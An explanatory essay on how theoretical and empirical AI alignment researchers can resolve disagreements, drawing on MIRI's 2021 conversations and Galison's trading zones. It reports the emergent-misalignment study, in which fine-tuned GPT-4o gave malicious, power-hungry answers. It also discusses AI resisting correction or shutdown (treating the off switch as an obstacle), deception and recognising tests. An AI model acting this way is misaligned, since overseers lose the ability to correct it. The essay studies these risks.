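# How theoretical and empirical AI alignment researchers can settle disagreements across different methods

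## Agent foundations and empirical alignment research

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to reliably do what the people responsible for it intend. Developers build a modern system by training a large neural network on data and human feedback. This produces billions of numbers that generate useful behaviour but that nobody can read as a list of goals. The system may therefore behave in ways its developers did not intend, as when a chatbot flatters users or invents facts. Alignment researchers worry about the same problem in systems that outperform people at most tasks, act on their own for long periods and might resist correction. They disagree about how likely such systems are to go wrong and about what kind of research could answer that question.

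Two communities work on the problem. Agent foundations research uses mathematics and philosophy to work out what agents, goals and optimization are, mostly without experiments on present AI systems. An agent here is anything that chooses its actions for their results, such as a person, a chess program or a firm. Empirical alignment research trains, tests and inspects existing AI systems to learn how to make them behave as intended. Much of it relies on the assumption, which researchers call "prosaic", that scaling up and refining present methods will lead to powerful AI, so that lessons from today's models carry over.

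### What the two groups do all week

Alex Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, describes his work as reading mathematics books, pacing around thinking, and trying to formulate and prove theorems. He also searches for earlier papers on his ideas and checks his reasoning with colleagues. He writes that he has never thought he needed to run an experiment next. Progress in this work means a definition that withstands criticism, a theorem about everything that meets the definition, or a proof that some hoped-for combination of properties is impossible.

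Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, is a typical result in agent foundations. They asked how a reasoner with limited computing time should assign probabilities to mathematical statements that it has not yet proved or refuted. Standard probability theory is little help because it assumes a reasoner who already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. Garrabrant's team treated the probabilities as prices in a betting market, where a share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement is true. They required that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy could make unlimited profits against those prices while risking only a limited loss. They proved that an algorithm can meet this requirement, and that any algorithm that does has other good properties. For example, its prices converge over time, and it recognizes patterns among statements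 long before it can prove them. Their algorithm is far too slow for practical use, but their aim was to define good reasoning under this kind of uncertainty and show that an algorithm can meet the definition.

An experimenter spends the week building training data and test situations, running them on several models, grading thousands of answers (often with another model as grader), and using control conditions to check whether something else explains the result. In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied insecure code without saying so. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these, it gave malicious or power-hungry answers about 20 percent of the time, while the original model almost never did. The effect largely disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for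 insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a security class. The team named the effect emergent misalignment, and within the year OpenAI researchers had linked it to "persona" features inside the model.

Experimenters also count published negative results as progress. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, part of an annual survey of the field, lists one such report from Google DeepMind's interpretability team. The team reported negative results for sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for breaking a network's internal activity into readable parts, and made the work a lower priority. Comparable cases are hard to name in agent foundations, where a theorist may abandon a definition because it is ugly or unhelpful, but no measurement forces the choice.

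### Origins, and the position in 2026

Agent foundations developed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had assumed that an AI smarter than people would also be morally better, but when he looked into it he concluded that he was completely wrong. MIRI dates its turn to alignment to around 2003, and in 2013 it made agent foundations its focus. The empirical community is younger and came largely from AI companies. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip using about 900 human judgements of which of two video clips looked better. That technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, later turned raw language models into usable chatbots and made alignment experiments part of how companies build products.

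MIRI ended its agent foundations team in 2024. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced that the institute's new top priority was public communication and policy change, because its leaders had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time. In June MIRI (2024) announced that the team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month to work independently. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who had sponsored the team, no longer expected this type of work to yield significant results soon enough. The leadership considered changing the team's focus, or hosting it as a separate group with restricted funding, but decided against both. MIRI called this parting ways, but Abram Demski (2024), writing in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* after more than a month out of a job, said the institute had "eliminated" the team.

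MIRI did not replace the team with another research group on agents. It turned to communications and to a technical governance team that advises on regulation. The stated reason for the closure was a lack of time. Yudkowsky and Soares had already been openly pessimistic in MIRI's published conversations with other researchers in 2021. They did not say that experimenters had been right about method, and the closure is not evidence that experimenters had been.

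The field that remained was small. In a comment on *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024*, Altair said that his own group, Dovetail, had averaged two staff through 2024. Arb Research's review for 2025 gave no headcount for agent foundations proper, but its counts for eight closely related theoretical agendas total between 14 and 73 full-time researchers. The same review put more than 500 people on "iterative alignment" alone, which nudges models toward better behaviour by adjusting their outputs, and another 50 to 100 on sparse autoencoders and similar tools. These figures are rough, since the reviewers spent about two hours on each entry, but it would take a tenfold error to change the overall comparison. Even the empirical researchers are a small minority at their companies, as safety staff made up less than 5 percent of the workforce at each of the five large companies in the review.

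Funding shifted in 2026. In June, according to Jack Clark's *Import AI 461* (2026), researchers from the alignment team of the UK government's AI Security Institute joined the nonprofit Timaeus to found Sequent, since renamed Resolution. Resolution plans to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, which alone could match the total number of theoretical researchers in 2025. Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic funder formerly known as Open Philanthropy, has committed $160 million to Resolution. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* gives the base amount as $108 million, with the other $52 million depending on hiring and computing needs. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026).

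This is a revival of theory more than of agent foundations. Timaeus is known for applying singular learning theory, a branch of mathematical statistics, to how neural networks learn. Resolution's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, has worked on ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves. In an interview summarised by Tom Reed, Irving argued that companies have neglected theory because tinkering kept working for them, and that AI can automate much of the theoretical work, from proposing conjectures to checking proofs. The founders of another new institute, RESI (the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence), come from cryptography and neighbouring fields. RESI aims for safety properties that designers specify in advance and can analyse before deployment.

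Yudkowsky and Irving debated at the ILIAD III conference in August 2026, and began by holding a hand high or low to show how much they disagreed with each claim. Yudkowsky said that current human institutions cannot align a superintelligence, and Irving held his hand high in response, according to gustaf's *Transcript* (2026). Both men think theory matters, so a preference for proofs does not determine a person's view of the odds of success. The Alignment Journal, a new peer-reviewed outlet, has theorists such as Vanessa Kosoy and Marcus Hutter on its boards alongside Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind, so the two communities have at least one place where they must judge work by common rules.

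### Altair's case for working without experiments

People often ask agent foundations researchers what experiments they plan to run, and Altair finds these conversations awkward for both sides. He explains that the field studies agents, which exist in the world, but uses almost purely mathematical methods, so it fits neither the usual model of science nor that of mathematics. Scientists look for theories that explain observed phenomena and predict new observations, while mathematicians derive theorems from axioms that need not describe the physical world. Agent foundations studies agents regardless of what they are made of, so researchers do not need to examine particular ones. Altair admits that the field has not yet decided which mathematical objects capture what it studies.

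Altair gives three reasons why experiments would not help him. First, powerful agents do not exist yet, and building one to study would be fatally dangerous by default. Second, existing models do not display the phenomenon he wants to understand, though he grants that other kinds of safety research can usefully experiment on them because that research addresses different questions. Third, he lacks understanding rather than data, whereas chemists needed data because everyday observation could never have pinned down the theory of matter. With AI, he argues, people already know the underlying laws, which are the mathematics of computation and the learning algorithms, and have to work out what follows from them. For example, they have to work out how many systems will show instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with different final goals to seek the same means, such as resources or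 their own survival. He models his approach on the theory of computation, which Alan Turing and others developed before anyone had built a general-purpose electronic computer.

The argument depends mostly on the second reason, which the longest comment under the essay disputed. The commenter, a self-described outsider to AI safety, pointed out that theories of agency can already be tested on humans, who are generally intelligent and act as agents some of the time, and on current AI models, which are somewhat agentic and easy to question repeatedly. The commenter saw little reason to trust a theory about the first powerful AI if it explains neither. Soares himself has predicted that the first such minds will be a tangle of parts with no separate component that holds the goal, so a theory too idealised to describe a person would fit them poorly. The commenter also argued that data are missing,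 because how well a given system can be described as an agent is a fact about that system that has to be investigated.

The same commenter argued against the hope that good mathematics will turn out to apply, saying that people remember the elegant structures that physics later used and forget the far larger number that never applied to anything. In the commenter's view, computation may have been a lucky case of an everyday notion with a clean formal core. The commenter quoted an older exchange in support. It began with a hypothetical in which some early astronomers insist that planets follow a simple curve, while others say that nature is too messy for that. The first group is wrong about circles, but its descendants find the answer. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, had replied that the moral reverses if the subject is what makes people happy or what makes start-ups succeed, where people looking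 for simple curves would write ever more elegant equations and learn nothing. Ngo commented on Altair's essay that he had since changed his mind dramatically, and now thinks even sociology and ethics should be treated more like physics.

Another reader defended the record of pure thought. Einstein's analysis of simultaneity, Landauer's limit on the energy needed to erase information, information theory and Turing machines all began as conceptual or mathematical work. This reader added that most experiments lead nowhere too, and that counting failures leaves out how valuable the few successes were. The critic replied that scientists later tested those ideas rigorously and rejected competing ones, and that Altair proposes to skip this step.

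Altair wrote that Turing wanted to understand computation so that people could build better computers. Another commenter recalled from Andrew Hodges's biography that the 1936 paper addressed a problem in pure logic, David Hilbert's question of whether a mechanical procedure could decide if any given formula is provable. If that is right, the example supports the claim that thought alone can produce the right concept. It gives much weaker support to the claim that researchers can produce one for a known engineering purpose and by a deadline, which is what agent foundations needs.

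In his replies, Altair explains that by "experiments" he meant things like running PyTorch, the standard software for training neural networks, not all contact with reality. He worries constantly about whether his assumptions match the world, and once he has a theory that makes strong claims, he will look for ways to apply it. After a little over three years he does not have one, and he would not be surprised to need a few more. His claim has thus changed from experiments being irrelevant to their being premature, which is easier to defend but harder to check. A commenter who compared the field to string theory asked for any testable prediction about present or near-future systems. Another offered one about how language models learn from examples in a prompt, which is among several cases where mathematical theories have been applied to real networks. Altair does not say how an outsider could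 tell whether his theory is delayed or will never arrive.

### How much of the remaining work is empirical

Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, took the opposite view in a 2022 exchange on the forum LessWrong. She expected the vast majority of the technical work needed to reduce the risk of an AI takeover to be empirical, measured by either hours of labour or credit for the result. Among researchers who shared her picture of the problem, she was usually more excited about those running experiments. The main theoretical work that excited her was the Alignment Research Center's, and she disclosed that its founder was her husband.

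Oliver Habryka objected that five years of empirical alignment research had mostly made AI systems more capable and had brought almost no progress on alignment, apart from work on seeing inside models. He also asked how anyone could be unexcited about theory when theorists had discovered the problem. Cotra agreed that they had, but gave this less weight. She wrote that a founding chief executive often ends up with about a tenth of a company that has grown large, and she expected the early thinkers' share of the credit to shrink in the same way. She thought the theory that identified the danger had been valuable, but she was much less impressed by theory that tried to solve it, such as logical induction. She valued the experiments as practice and did not claim that the papers were enlightening. In her view, a laboratory that learns early how to make AI systems find the flaws in one another's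 work will be able to supervise stronger systems later, though she was unsure how well this practice was going.

These forecasts came from informed people and remain unsettled after four years. Staffing in the field has shifted in line with Cotra's view. But Irving, whom a participant in that exchange listed among the pioneers of empirical alignment work, now leads research at the field's best-funded theory group.

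Some theorists would reject the comparison because they think agency deserves study for its own sake. One commenter on Altair's essay described a broad field of "thinking-studies" that already includes Turing on computation, Darwin on evolution and Noam Chomsky on syntax, and that will keep branching without reaching a final theory of agents. Altair says that he wants to understand agency in any system, though he emphasizes that his entire purpose is to reduce the risk from AI. The argument for this breadth is practical. A researcher who studies only questions with a visible safety use has already guessed what the dangerous system will look like, and the work suffers if that system turns out not to resemble a language model. Altair's critic objected that if the subject is a branch of mathematics not specifically aimed at the AI problem, people who give money to solve that problem have no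 reason to pay for it.

### Why each group needs the other's answers

Funders have to decide how much theoretical work is worth relative to empirical work. Resolution holds that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments", and that even a pseudo-proof is worth hundreds. Cotra's division of credit implies nearly the reverse. A foundation with $160 million to give has to choose some such ratio, but the two communities have no common way of working one out. Each can show good results by its own standard indefinitely, and the foundation can't use either standard to estimate what another million dollars would achieve in the other community.

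RESI makes the old point that safety testing can find failures but cannot show that whole classes of failure are absent. AI adds a further difficulty, because the next model may recognise a test for what it is or have options that the present one lacked. Applying a good test result to the next model therefore requires an argument about what changes as capability grows, and no amount of data on the weaker model can replace that argument. Arb Research spells out the assumptions behind iterative alignment, including that progress is generally smooth, that AI systems will find deception hard to carry off without practice, and that training does not produce a network that runs its own internal search for its own goal. Experimenters rely daily on these claims about agents and optimization, and theorists are trying to work out when they hold.

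Theorists also need experiments. A theorem about agents applies only to systems that meet its definition of an agent, and researchers have to measure whether trained networks meet that definition, or come closer to meeting it as they grow. Altair's belief that present models do not show the phenomenon is itself an empirical claim. If he is wrong, researchers in his field have for years passed up evidence that was easy to get. If he is right, much of what experimenters have learned from present models may not apply to the future systems they are worried about.

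## Sorting a disagreement by what could settle it

Theorists and experimenters who disagree should first ask what could settle the question. They can't use an experiment to settle what a word means, or a definition to show what a trained network will do. Two people can argue for hours if one keeps offering measurements while the other doubts a claim that no measurement of a current system could establish. Most disagreements about alignment fall into five kinds.

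| Kind of disagreement | How to recognise it in a conversation | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Words | Both people describe each concrete case the same way but label it differently | Dropping the word and saying what it stood for |
| Present systems | Someone can name a measurement to make this month, and the two expect different results | An experiment, or a look at the records |
| Extension to stronger systems | Both accept the data, but one expects the pattern to break later | Tests on a range of models plus a theory of what changes with capability, and eventually the stronger systems themselves |
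| Weight of a long argument | Neither can name a false step, yet one refuses the conclusion, or the talk turns to what makes a theory trustworthy | A proof, an independent derivation, or a record of successful predictions by the same reasoning |
| Priorities or values | The two would recommend different actions even if they agreed on every fact | No fact alone, but they can agree on a procedure, a division of resources or a next step |

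A single debate usually contains several of these, so it is individual claims that need sorting, not whole debates or the people in them.

It also helps to rate what a conversation achieved. A disagreement is "settled" if both sides accept one answer, "narrowed" if the gap between them has shrunk, "clarified" if they agree on what divides them, and "unmoved" if nothing has changed. One person thinking they understand the other is not enough for "clarified", because the other person has to agree.

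### The Late 2021 MIRI Conversations

Between September and November 2021, MIRI researchers argued in a chatroom with people from other alignment, forecasting and strategy groups. MIRI published the logs, nearly 200,000 words, almost unedited so that outsiders could see the debate. Yudkowsky took part in almost every exchange, mainly with Ngo, Christiano and Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind. The forecaster Carl Shulman, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Cotra also joined in. Much of the argument was about whether abstract reasoning about agents or experience with existing technology is the better guide to powerful AI. The sides did not match theorists and experimenters exactly, since Christiano was by then running a theory group.

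Soares moderated some of the talks between Yudkowsky and Ngo. He restated what one was asking of the other, suggested topics, and offered to "beep" when the discussion became too vague. Shah wrote summaries of the debate and sent them to Yudkowsky and Ngo, whose corrections exposed several misreadings. Yudkowsky objected to "main argument" because he had tailored his answers to Ngo's questions and would have answered someone else differently. Ngo objected to "narrow AI" because he had meant every system not intelligent and agentic enough to destroy the world.

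Yudkowsky uses the term "pivotal act" for an action that stops any later AI from destroying the world. His central claim was that only a system that searches through possible futures and picks plans leading to a chosen one could carry out such an act, and that such a system is very dangerous by default. Soares compared a good plan to a laser beam that has to refocus in fog and redirect around mirrors to hit a small, distant target. In this comparison, a human reaching for the off switch is another obstacle the plan has to get around.

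Ngo doubted that this picture, which Yudkowsky calls consequentialism, predicts much about real systems. He expected AI to surpass people in many kinds of research while it was still far from general intelligence. Christiano thought the basic technology already existed in systems like GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and that its effects would grow steadily as companies scaled it up. Yudkowsky expected the decisive system to come as a surprise and to become powerful very quickly. Shah agreed that high-impact plans need consequentialist reasoning, but thought there was a fair chance it would end up aimed at good enough goals without much effort.

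### Two uses for "corrigibility"

Corrigibility is, roughly, an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. In *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*, the two disagreed about whether it is "anti-natural", meaning at odds with whatever makes a system good at planning. Shah brought up cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a design in which the AI is unsure what people want, infers it from their behaviour, and pursues its best estimate. He pointed out that such a system would at first ask questions and avoid irreversible steps. Yudkowsky answered that it would stop accepting correction once it had learned enough, and that nobody knows how to ensure it learns the right thing. Soares added that the purpose of corrigibility is to survive a failure to build the system properly on the first try.

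Shah then realised that he had confused two ideas, which he and his former colleagues had once distinguished by naming one after MIRI and the other after Christiano. By the next morning he had concluded that everyone had the same behaviour in mind but perhaps wanted it for different reasons. Yudkowsky wanted it as protection against mistakes, while others may have wanted it as a way to home in on what people value. Shah conceded that CIRL does not help with mistakes, but maintained that it does help, at least in principle, with homing in on values. This partly clarified the dispute, but Soares was still not confident that Shah had understood, and listed some statements he could use to check.

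A shorter exchange shows how to test whether a dispute is about words. In a written statement of his views, Ngo referred to "oracle AGIs", and Yudkowsky asked what the term meant. Ngo deleted it and wrote about AI systems that answer questions instead. Yudkowsky replied that his objection applied equally to those, and asked what restricted set of questions could save the world without dangerous machinery behind the answers. His objection still applied after Ngo removed the term, so the disagreement was not about the term.

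Vague phrases cause the same trouble. Shah suggested that a major crux was whether limited AI systems could help with alignment research. Yudkowsky asked for examples, and Shah described AI tools that would name the parts of a neural network, rewrite the network as readable code, or search for inputs that make it misbehave. Yudkowsky had thought of similar tools, but he expected them at best to provide stronger evidence that a system was planning to kill people, with no way to make it stop. Shah concluded that this was not the crux, because they largely agreed about the tools and disagreed about how hard the rest of the problem was.

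### Facts about AlphaGo and GPT-3

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about how big a leap DeepMind had made with its Go programs, which overtook the best human players in 2016. According to MIRI's transcript, Christiano checked this against existing records by comparing DeepMind's published ratings with the earlier rate of progress. He first estimated that its strongest program was five or six years ahead of that trend, then revised this to about ten years and conceded that it was "just a lot bigger than 5". This narrowed their factual disagreement but did little to settle the larger argument, since Christiano expected that they would still draw different lessons from the same numbers.

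Ngo and Yudkowsky had less success settling whether GPT-3 could discuss science better than a person at the tenth percentile of intelligence. Ngo proposed giving such a person an economics textbook for a month, then asking both the person and GPT-3 what inflation is and what happens to a price when supply rises. Yudkowsky objected that GPT-3 had not learned from textbooks, and that a fair comparison would have the person read about a thousand Reddit arguments on inflation and practise producing more of them. He then doubted that the result would matter, because he thought rearranging sentences about economics had as little to do with scientific talent as a calculator's arithmetic does.

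Ngo proposed a harder test, in which a later GPT holds its own in a debate with an economics professor. Yudkowsky said that a system could do this by repeating points it had read and still be unable to do science. He didn't trust peer review enough for accepted papers to count either. Ngo remarked that this made it harder to find tests on which their predictions would differ, and the dispute ended unresolved. Yudkowsky's real claim was about what such systems lack and what will happen when a later system has it, though the question had sounded like one about a present system. Experimenters can avoid wasted work by asking, before they build anything, what each side would conclude from each possible result. If one side would conclude nothing whatever the result, the experiment addresses the wrong question.

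### One history, two forecasts

Christiano and Yudkowsky did agree on how to describe their main difference. Yudkowsky thinks of the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an invention, like the Wright brothers' aeroplane, which flew when earlier machines had not. Christiano thinks of AI as an industry in which many people compete to improve the same measures and progress on them is fairly smooth. Cotra noticed that the Wright brothers' first flight fits both views, corresponding to a future AGI on Yudkowsky's and to AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom, on Christiano's. On Christiano's view, the present corresponds to the later decades in which aviation grew into a business.

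Both accounts fit the past, and Yudkowsky and Christiano each considered his own the ordinary one. Each therefore asked the other for a bold near-term prediction and was disappointed. Yudkowsky expected that if they tried to bet, he would point to a trend, Christiano would say he also expected it to continue, and they would have nothing to bet on.

The best candidate for an early test was the size of future breakthroughs. Christiano said it would surprise him if a single clever idea did more good than spending four times as much on computing. He estimated that the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, brought a gain of ten to a hundred times for translation, and he did not expect another gain that large. Yudkowsky expected more gains of that size. They still had to decide what counts as one idea and which measurements to use, so they had clarified their disagreement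 but not narrowed it.

Shah and Yudkowsky reached a similar point about training. Suppose people train a system on tasks such as replying to emails, where it is too weak to do harm and they can judge its answers. Yudkowsky expected its planning ability, but not its willingness to accept correction, to carry over to far more dangerous tasks. Part of his evidence was that MIRI and visitors to its workshops had tried and failed to find a mathematical description of an agent that lets people shut it down without wanting them to. Shah saw no strong reason to expect either safety or disaster. He pointed out that a robot trained only on driving blue cars could presumably still drive a red one, so unfamiliarity alone is little reason to expect training to fail.

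The two men now agreed that their dispute was about which abilities carry over. A theorem about planning systems could help settle it, and so could measurements of whether skill and correctability fade at the same rate on unfamiliar tasks as models grow.

### A proof that did not separate the two sides

A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's view on the main dispute, and people can easily mistake a dramatic event for one. In late September 2021, Yudkowsky was looking for an event that would fit his picture of the future better than Christiano's. According to MIRI's transcript, he suggested AI proving the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, before it had greatly sped up the world economy. Yudkowsky thought this might not fit Christiano's picture, because Christiano expected AI to have large economic effects before it became dangerous,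 and a proof in pure mathematics earns very little.

Christiano put the chance that an automated proof would come before the world economy was growing at a sustained 7 percent a year at one third, and guessed that Yudkowsky would say more than 90 percent. Yudkowsky said that any high number from him would mostly reflect doubt that such growth would arrive before the world ended. He put the chance of a proof before the end of the world at 40 percent if the end was about five years away and 65 percent if it was further off. The next day Christiano said that a proof was "not that surprising". Yudkowsky also told Ngo that he was "pretty fine" with AI proving the hypothesis before any catastrophe, though not with AI designing nanomachinery.

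The proof came on November 20, 2026. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that Levent Alpöge found it with Anthropic's AI, Claude, and released it as 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, which independent mathematicians verified the next day. The International Monetary Fund expected world growth of 3.1 percent for the year, far below 7 percent, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). The event that Christiano had given a one-in-three chance had therefore happened.

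This should move people only a little, as can be seen from the Bayes factor, which is the probability of a result on one view divided by its probability on the other. Yudkowsky never gave a number for Christiano's exact event, but his figures for a proof before the end of the world, 0.40 and 0.65, can serve as an upper limit. Dividing them by Christiano's 0.33 gives a factor between 1.2 and about 2. Someone who started evenly split between the two views would move to between 55 and 66 percent in Yudkowsky's favour. That shift would concern AI and the economy, and would leave open how hard alignment is.

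People then read the proof in line with what they already believed. In a post quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Yudkowsky called the proof the "coal mine canary" for dangerously advanced AI. He argued that the same methods should work on anything with a definite test, including making better AI. In 2021 he had suspected that methods still far from AGI might settle the hypothesis. Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, agreed that progress would be fast but hoped that AI might be able to automate safety research too, because superhuman research had arrived before broad autonomy in the real world and Claude had worked hard without apparent cheating. A commenter replied that this is good news only for someone who thinks alignment is about as hard as the Riemann hypothesis.

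The proof was still informative about speed. Mowshowitz notes that as recently as July, the forecasting site Metaculus had projected a solution in the 2040s. But a result can surprise nearly everyone and still not help decide between two particular views. Yudkowsky had rightly asked in 2021 whether a proof would make Christiano worry that he was living in Yudkowsky's world, and Christiano's reply gave no sign that it would. The two eventually found something to bet on, a mathematics olympiad.

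### How far to trust an abstraction

Ngo's deepest disagreement with Yudkowsky was about how much an abstract theory can support before it has predicted anything. Ngo asked for impressive advance predictions from the theory of consequentialism. Yudkowsky replied that this was the wrong standard. Newton's theory of gravity is a claim about the world, and astronomers could use it to predict an unseen planet, Neptune, but people trust probability theory, a tool for reasoning, without any discovery like that. In his view, Ngo should have asked how anyone knows that real AI systems will come close to the abstraction.

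Ngo answered that he first needed to know whether the abstraction was clear enough to predict anything. Yudkowsky had it in his head and Ngo did not, so hearing Yudkowsky say that something followed from it was like hearing George Soros say that something followed from his theory of reflexivity. A full explanation would have been best, but Ngo wanted predictions as a substitute, so that he could tell whether the abstraction was a precise concept or an evocative metaphor. Many forecasters share Ngo's distrust of long arguments.

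The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains that this kind of dispute lasts because researchers check conceptual work mainly by thinking about it, and they disagree about which existing work is any good. By contrast, they can check empirical alignment work against experiments and formal work against proofs. A theorist can make conceptual work easier to check by turning part of an argument into a theorem or by describing one possible future in full. In the discussion that closed the series, one contributor warned that people who reason only about general properties may combine properties that cannot coexist, like someone who claims to picture a number that is both odd and even.

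In Issawiki's *Late 2021 MIRI conversations*, a set of notes on the logs, one reader complains that Ngo and Yudkowsky spent too much time on principles of reasoning and too little on AI, and wishes that Soares had moderated more forcefully. In the closing discussion, *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* (2022), Ngo instead thought that different attitudes to high-level abstractions had held back the arguments about AI, and that these differences were hard to pin down, let alone resolve. More debate would probably run into the same obstacle. He proposed instead to understand Yudkowsky's worldview well enough to derive its conclusions himself, and to look for new explanations that would lead to clearer cruxes.

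This proposal is demanding, but it suits the problem. A critic who tries to rebuild an argument will either stop depending on its author's intuition or be able to identify the step where the attempt failed. One risk is that someone who spends months working within a worldview may come to find it natural without gaining any evidence for it. Ngo's comment on Altair's essay shows that he later moved toward Yudkowsky's attitude, but he wrote it years after the talks, so it is weak evidence that the talks worked.

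The conversations did not change the participants' views on how hard alignment is. Ngo still did not find Yudkowsky's intuitions compelling enough to support his conclusions. The two also made no progress on their dispute about abstractions, because they gave different accounts of what divided them. The conversations did clarify a few disputes and narrow one estimate about Go. That is modest for 200,000 words, but it gives later researchers better questions to start from.

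### Disputes about values

One obstacle in the logs was the risk of publishing certain ideas. Yudkowsky said he had specific ideas about how to build AGI that would support his case, but that publishing them would be harmful if they were right. Ngo asked how they could make progress without spreading dangerous information. Whether to publish depends partly on the factual question of how much disclosure would speed up dangerous AI. It also depends on how much added danger is worth accepting for a better-tested argument, which is a judgement about priorities that two people with identical forecasts could make differently.

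Parker (2024), in *Bioethics and the value of disagreement*, explains why scientists' methods for resolving factual disputes are poorly suited to conflicts of values. In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design and publish a joint study, but must first agree on what evidence would resolve their dispute. In a conflict of values, there may be no such evidence. Facts and values are also hard to separate in bioethics, and a process built around scientific expertise can push aside the people the decision affects. The same applies to AI, where most of the people at risk belong to neither research community.

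Parker proposes "adversarial cooperation" instead. A trusted facilitator brings together the opposing sides and other affected people, and they agree on the process and how to judge it. They map the values at stake separately from the agreed and contested facts, and may use an ordinary adversarial collaboration to test a factual claim. They then choose at least one practical step, carry it out, evaluate it, and publish a joint account that includes their remaining disagreements. Participants don't have to expect consensus. Parker presents this as a sketch whose practical value still needs evaluation.

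Using this method in the dispute over Yudkowsky's secrecy would have separated the forecast of harm from the question of how much harm to risk. The two men might then have agreed on a limited step, such as letting a reader they both trusted examine the details in confidence. A foundation dividing money between theory and experiment could likewise ask both groups to forecast what a grant would achieve, decide openly which failures it most wants to avoid, and set a date to review the split.

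## How theorists and experimenters build a working language

Two groups can agree on a practical step, or on what would settle a claim, only if they can describe it in terms they both use. Ngo and Yudkowsky often lacked such terms, as their argument over "consequentialism" showed. Theorists and experimenters in physics have had similar trouble for more than a century, but they have still built radar sets, nuclear weapons and particle detectors together.

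### Several communities inside physics

In *Trading Zone*, the historian of science Peter Galison divides twentieth-century physicists into theorists, experimenters and instrument makers. Each group has its own journals and conferences, and few people move between them. Physicists admire Enrico Fermi partly because he did important work in both theory and experiment.

The groups also accept claims for different reasons. Experimenters accept an effect when it persists as they change the sample or the temperature, or when a more powerful instrument shows it more directly. Theorists accept a particle when every attempt to leave it out breaks something else, such as the conservation of charge. The groups don't go through upheavals together, either. When quantum mechanics overturned theory in 1926 and 1927, experimenters went on measuring spectra and specific heats much as before.

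Thomas Kuhn had argued that scientists on either side of a revolution mean different things by the same words, so no one can fully translate between them. In *Trading with the Enemy*, Galison (2010) recalls realising that, by Kuhn's criteria, this independence put the theorists and experimenters of a single year just as far apart. He had wanted to show that its layers made physics strong, but had ended up with "delaminating plywood", whose layers were separating.

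Yet physicists have compared theories whose basic terms differed. In the early 1900s Max Abraham, Hendrik Lorentz, Henri Poincaré and Albert Einstein had rival accounts of the electron. Abraham and Lorentz thought its mass came entirely from its own electromagnetic field. Einstein left aside what electrons are made of and began with clocks and rulers. All four nevertheless accepted that Walter Kaufmann's measurements of how electric and magnetic fields deflected fast electrons bore on their theories, so they could argue about the results without first agreeing on what mass was. Lorentz thought the results refuted his theory and wrote that he was at a loss. Einstein doubted that Kaufmann had done the experiment properly, but he did work out predictions for it.

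### From trade to a language

Galison found his answer in 1989, in the work of linguists who study ports and border regions. Two groups can agree to trade things while disagreeing about what they are. In one Colombian valley, some peasants believed that a banknote secretly baptised in place of a child would return to its owner and bring other notes with it. Landowners thought of money as neutral capital, but a peasant could still buy eggs in a landowner's shop.

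In physics, theorists exchange predictions for experimenters' results. A theorist may be certain that a particle exists because the theory fails without it, while the experimenter treats the prediction as one more thing to look for in the data. They need to agree only on what would count as detecting it. Galison calls this a trading zone, where groups with different aims and standards coordinate on particular tasks without agreeing on broader questions.

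If the trade continues, the groups develop an interlanguage, a simplified vocabulary they share. It may begin as a jargon, a handful of shared terms. A pidgin adds rules for combining terms and is enough for a limited purpose. A creole is rich enough for people to grow up speaking it. Galison modeled this on Police Motu, a language from what is now Papua New Guinea. Motu speakers used a simplified form of their language to trade pots for game. The colonial police adopted and extended it, and eventually broadcasters used it on the radio.

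A physics textbook shows what the simplification involves. In the 1960s James Bjorken and Sidney Drell planned a single book on quantum field theory but ended up writing two, one for experimenters and one for theorists. The experimenters' volume gives rules for drawing diagrams of particle collisions and turning them into probabilities, and the theorists' volume proves that the rules work. The central symbol stands for the wave function of a single particle in the first volume, and for something that can create and destroy particles at every point in space in the second. Readers of either book can still agree on how a photon recoils from an electron. Galison adds that some of the experimenters' calculations are more elaborate than the theorists' proofs, so the experimenters' version is not the easier one.

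In the smallest trading zone he describes, mathematicians and string theorists compared a single number. Mathematicians had long tried to count the curves of each type that fit on a certain geometrical space. They had found 2,875 of the first type and, in 1986, 609,250 of the second. Two Norwegian mathematicians then used a computer to count the third type and got 2,682,549,425. String theorists, using a method from physics that the mathematicians found incomprehensible, got 317,206,375. The Norwegians later found an error in their program, and the corrected program gave the physicists' number. Neither side yet understood the other's reasoning, but each now had a strong reason to learn it. Joint papers, conferences and graduate programmes followed.

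This progression is not inevitable. Some Korean-English pidgins from the Korean War vanished when the fighting stopped. After 1945, nuclear scientists, engineers and health physicists hoped to build "neutronics" into a field, but it more or less vanished too.

### Equivalent circuits at the radar laboratory

MIT set up its Radiation Laboratory in late 1940 to develop radar around a British device that produced microwaves. The laboratory arranged its workspace by the parts of a radar set, so people working on the same part sat together whatever their training. An engineer who had recorded sound for the film studio MGM shared a corner with a physicist from Yale. One experimental physicist said this mattered because seminars rarely went into enough detail to be useful and people did not read the written reports.

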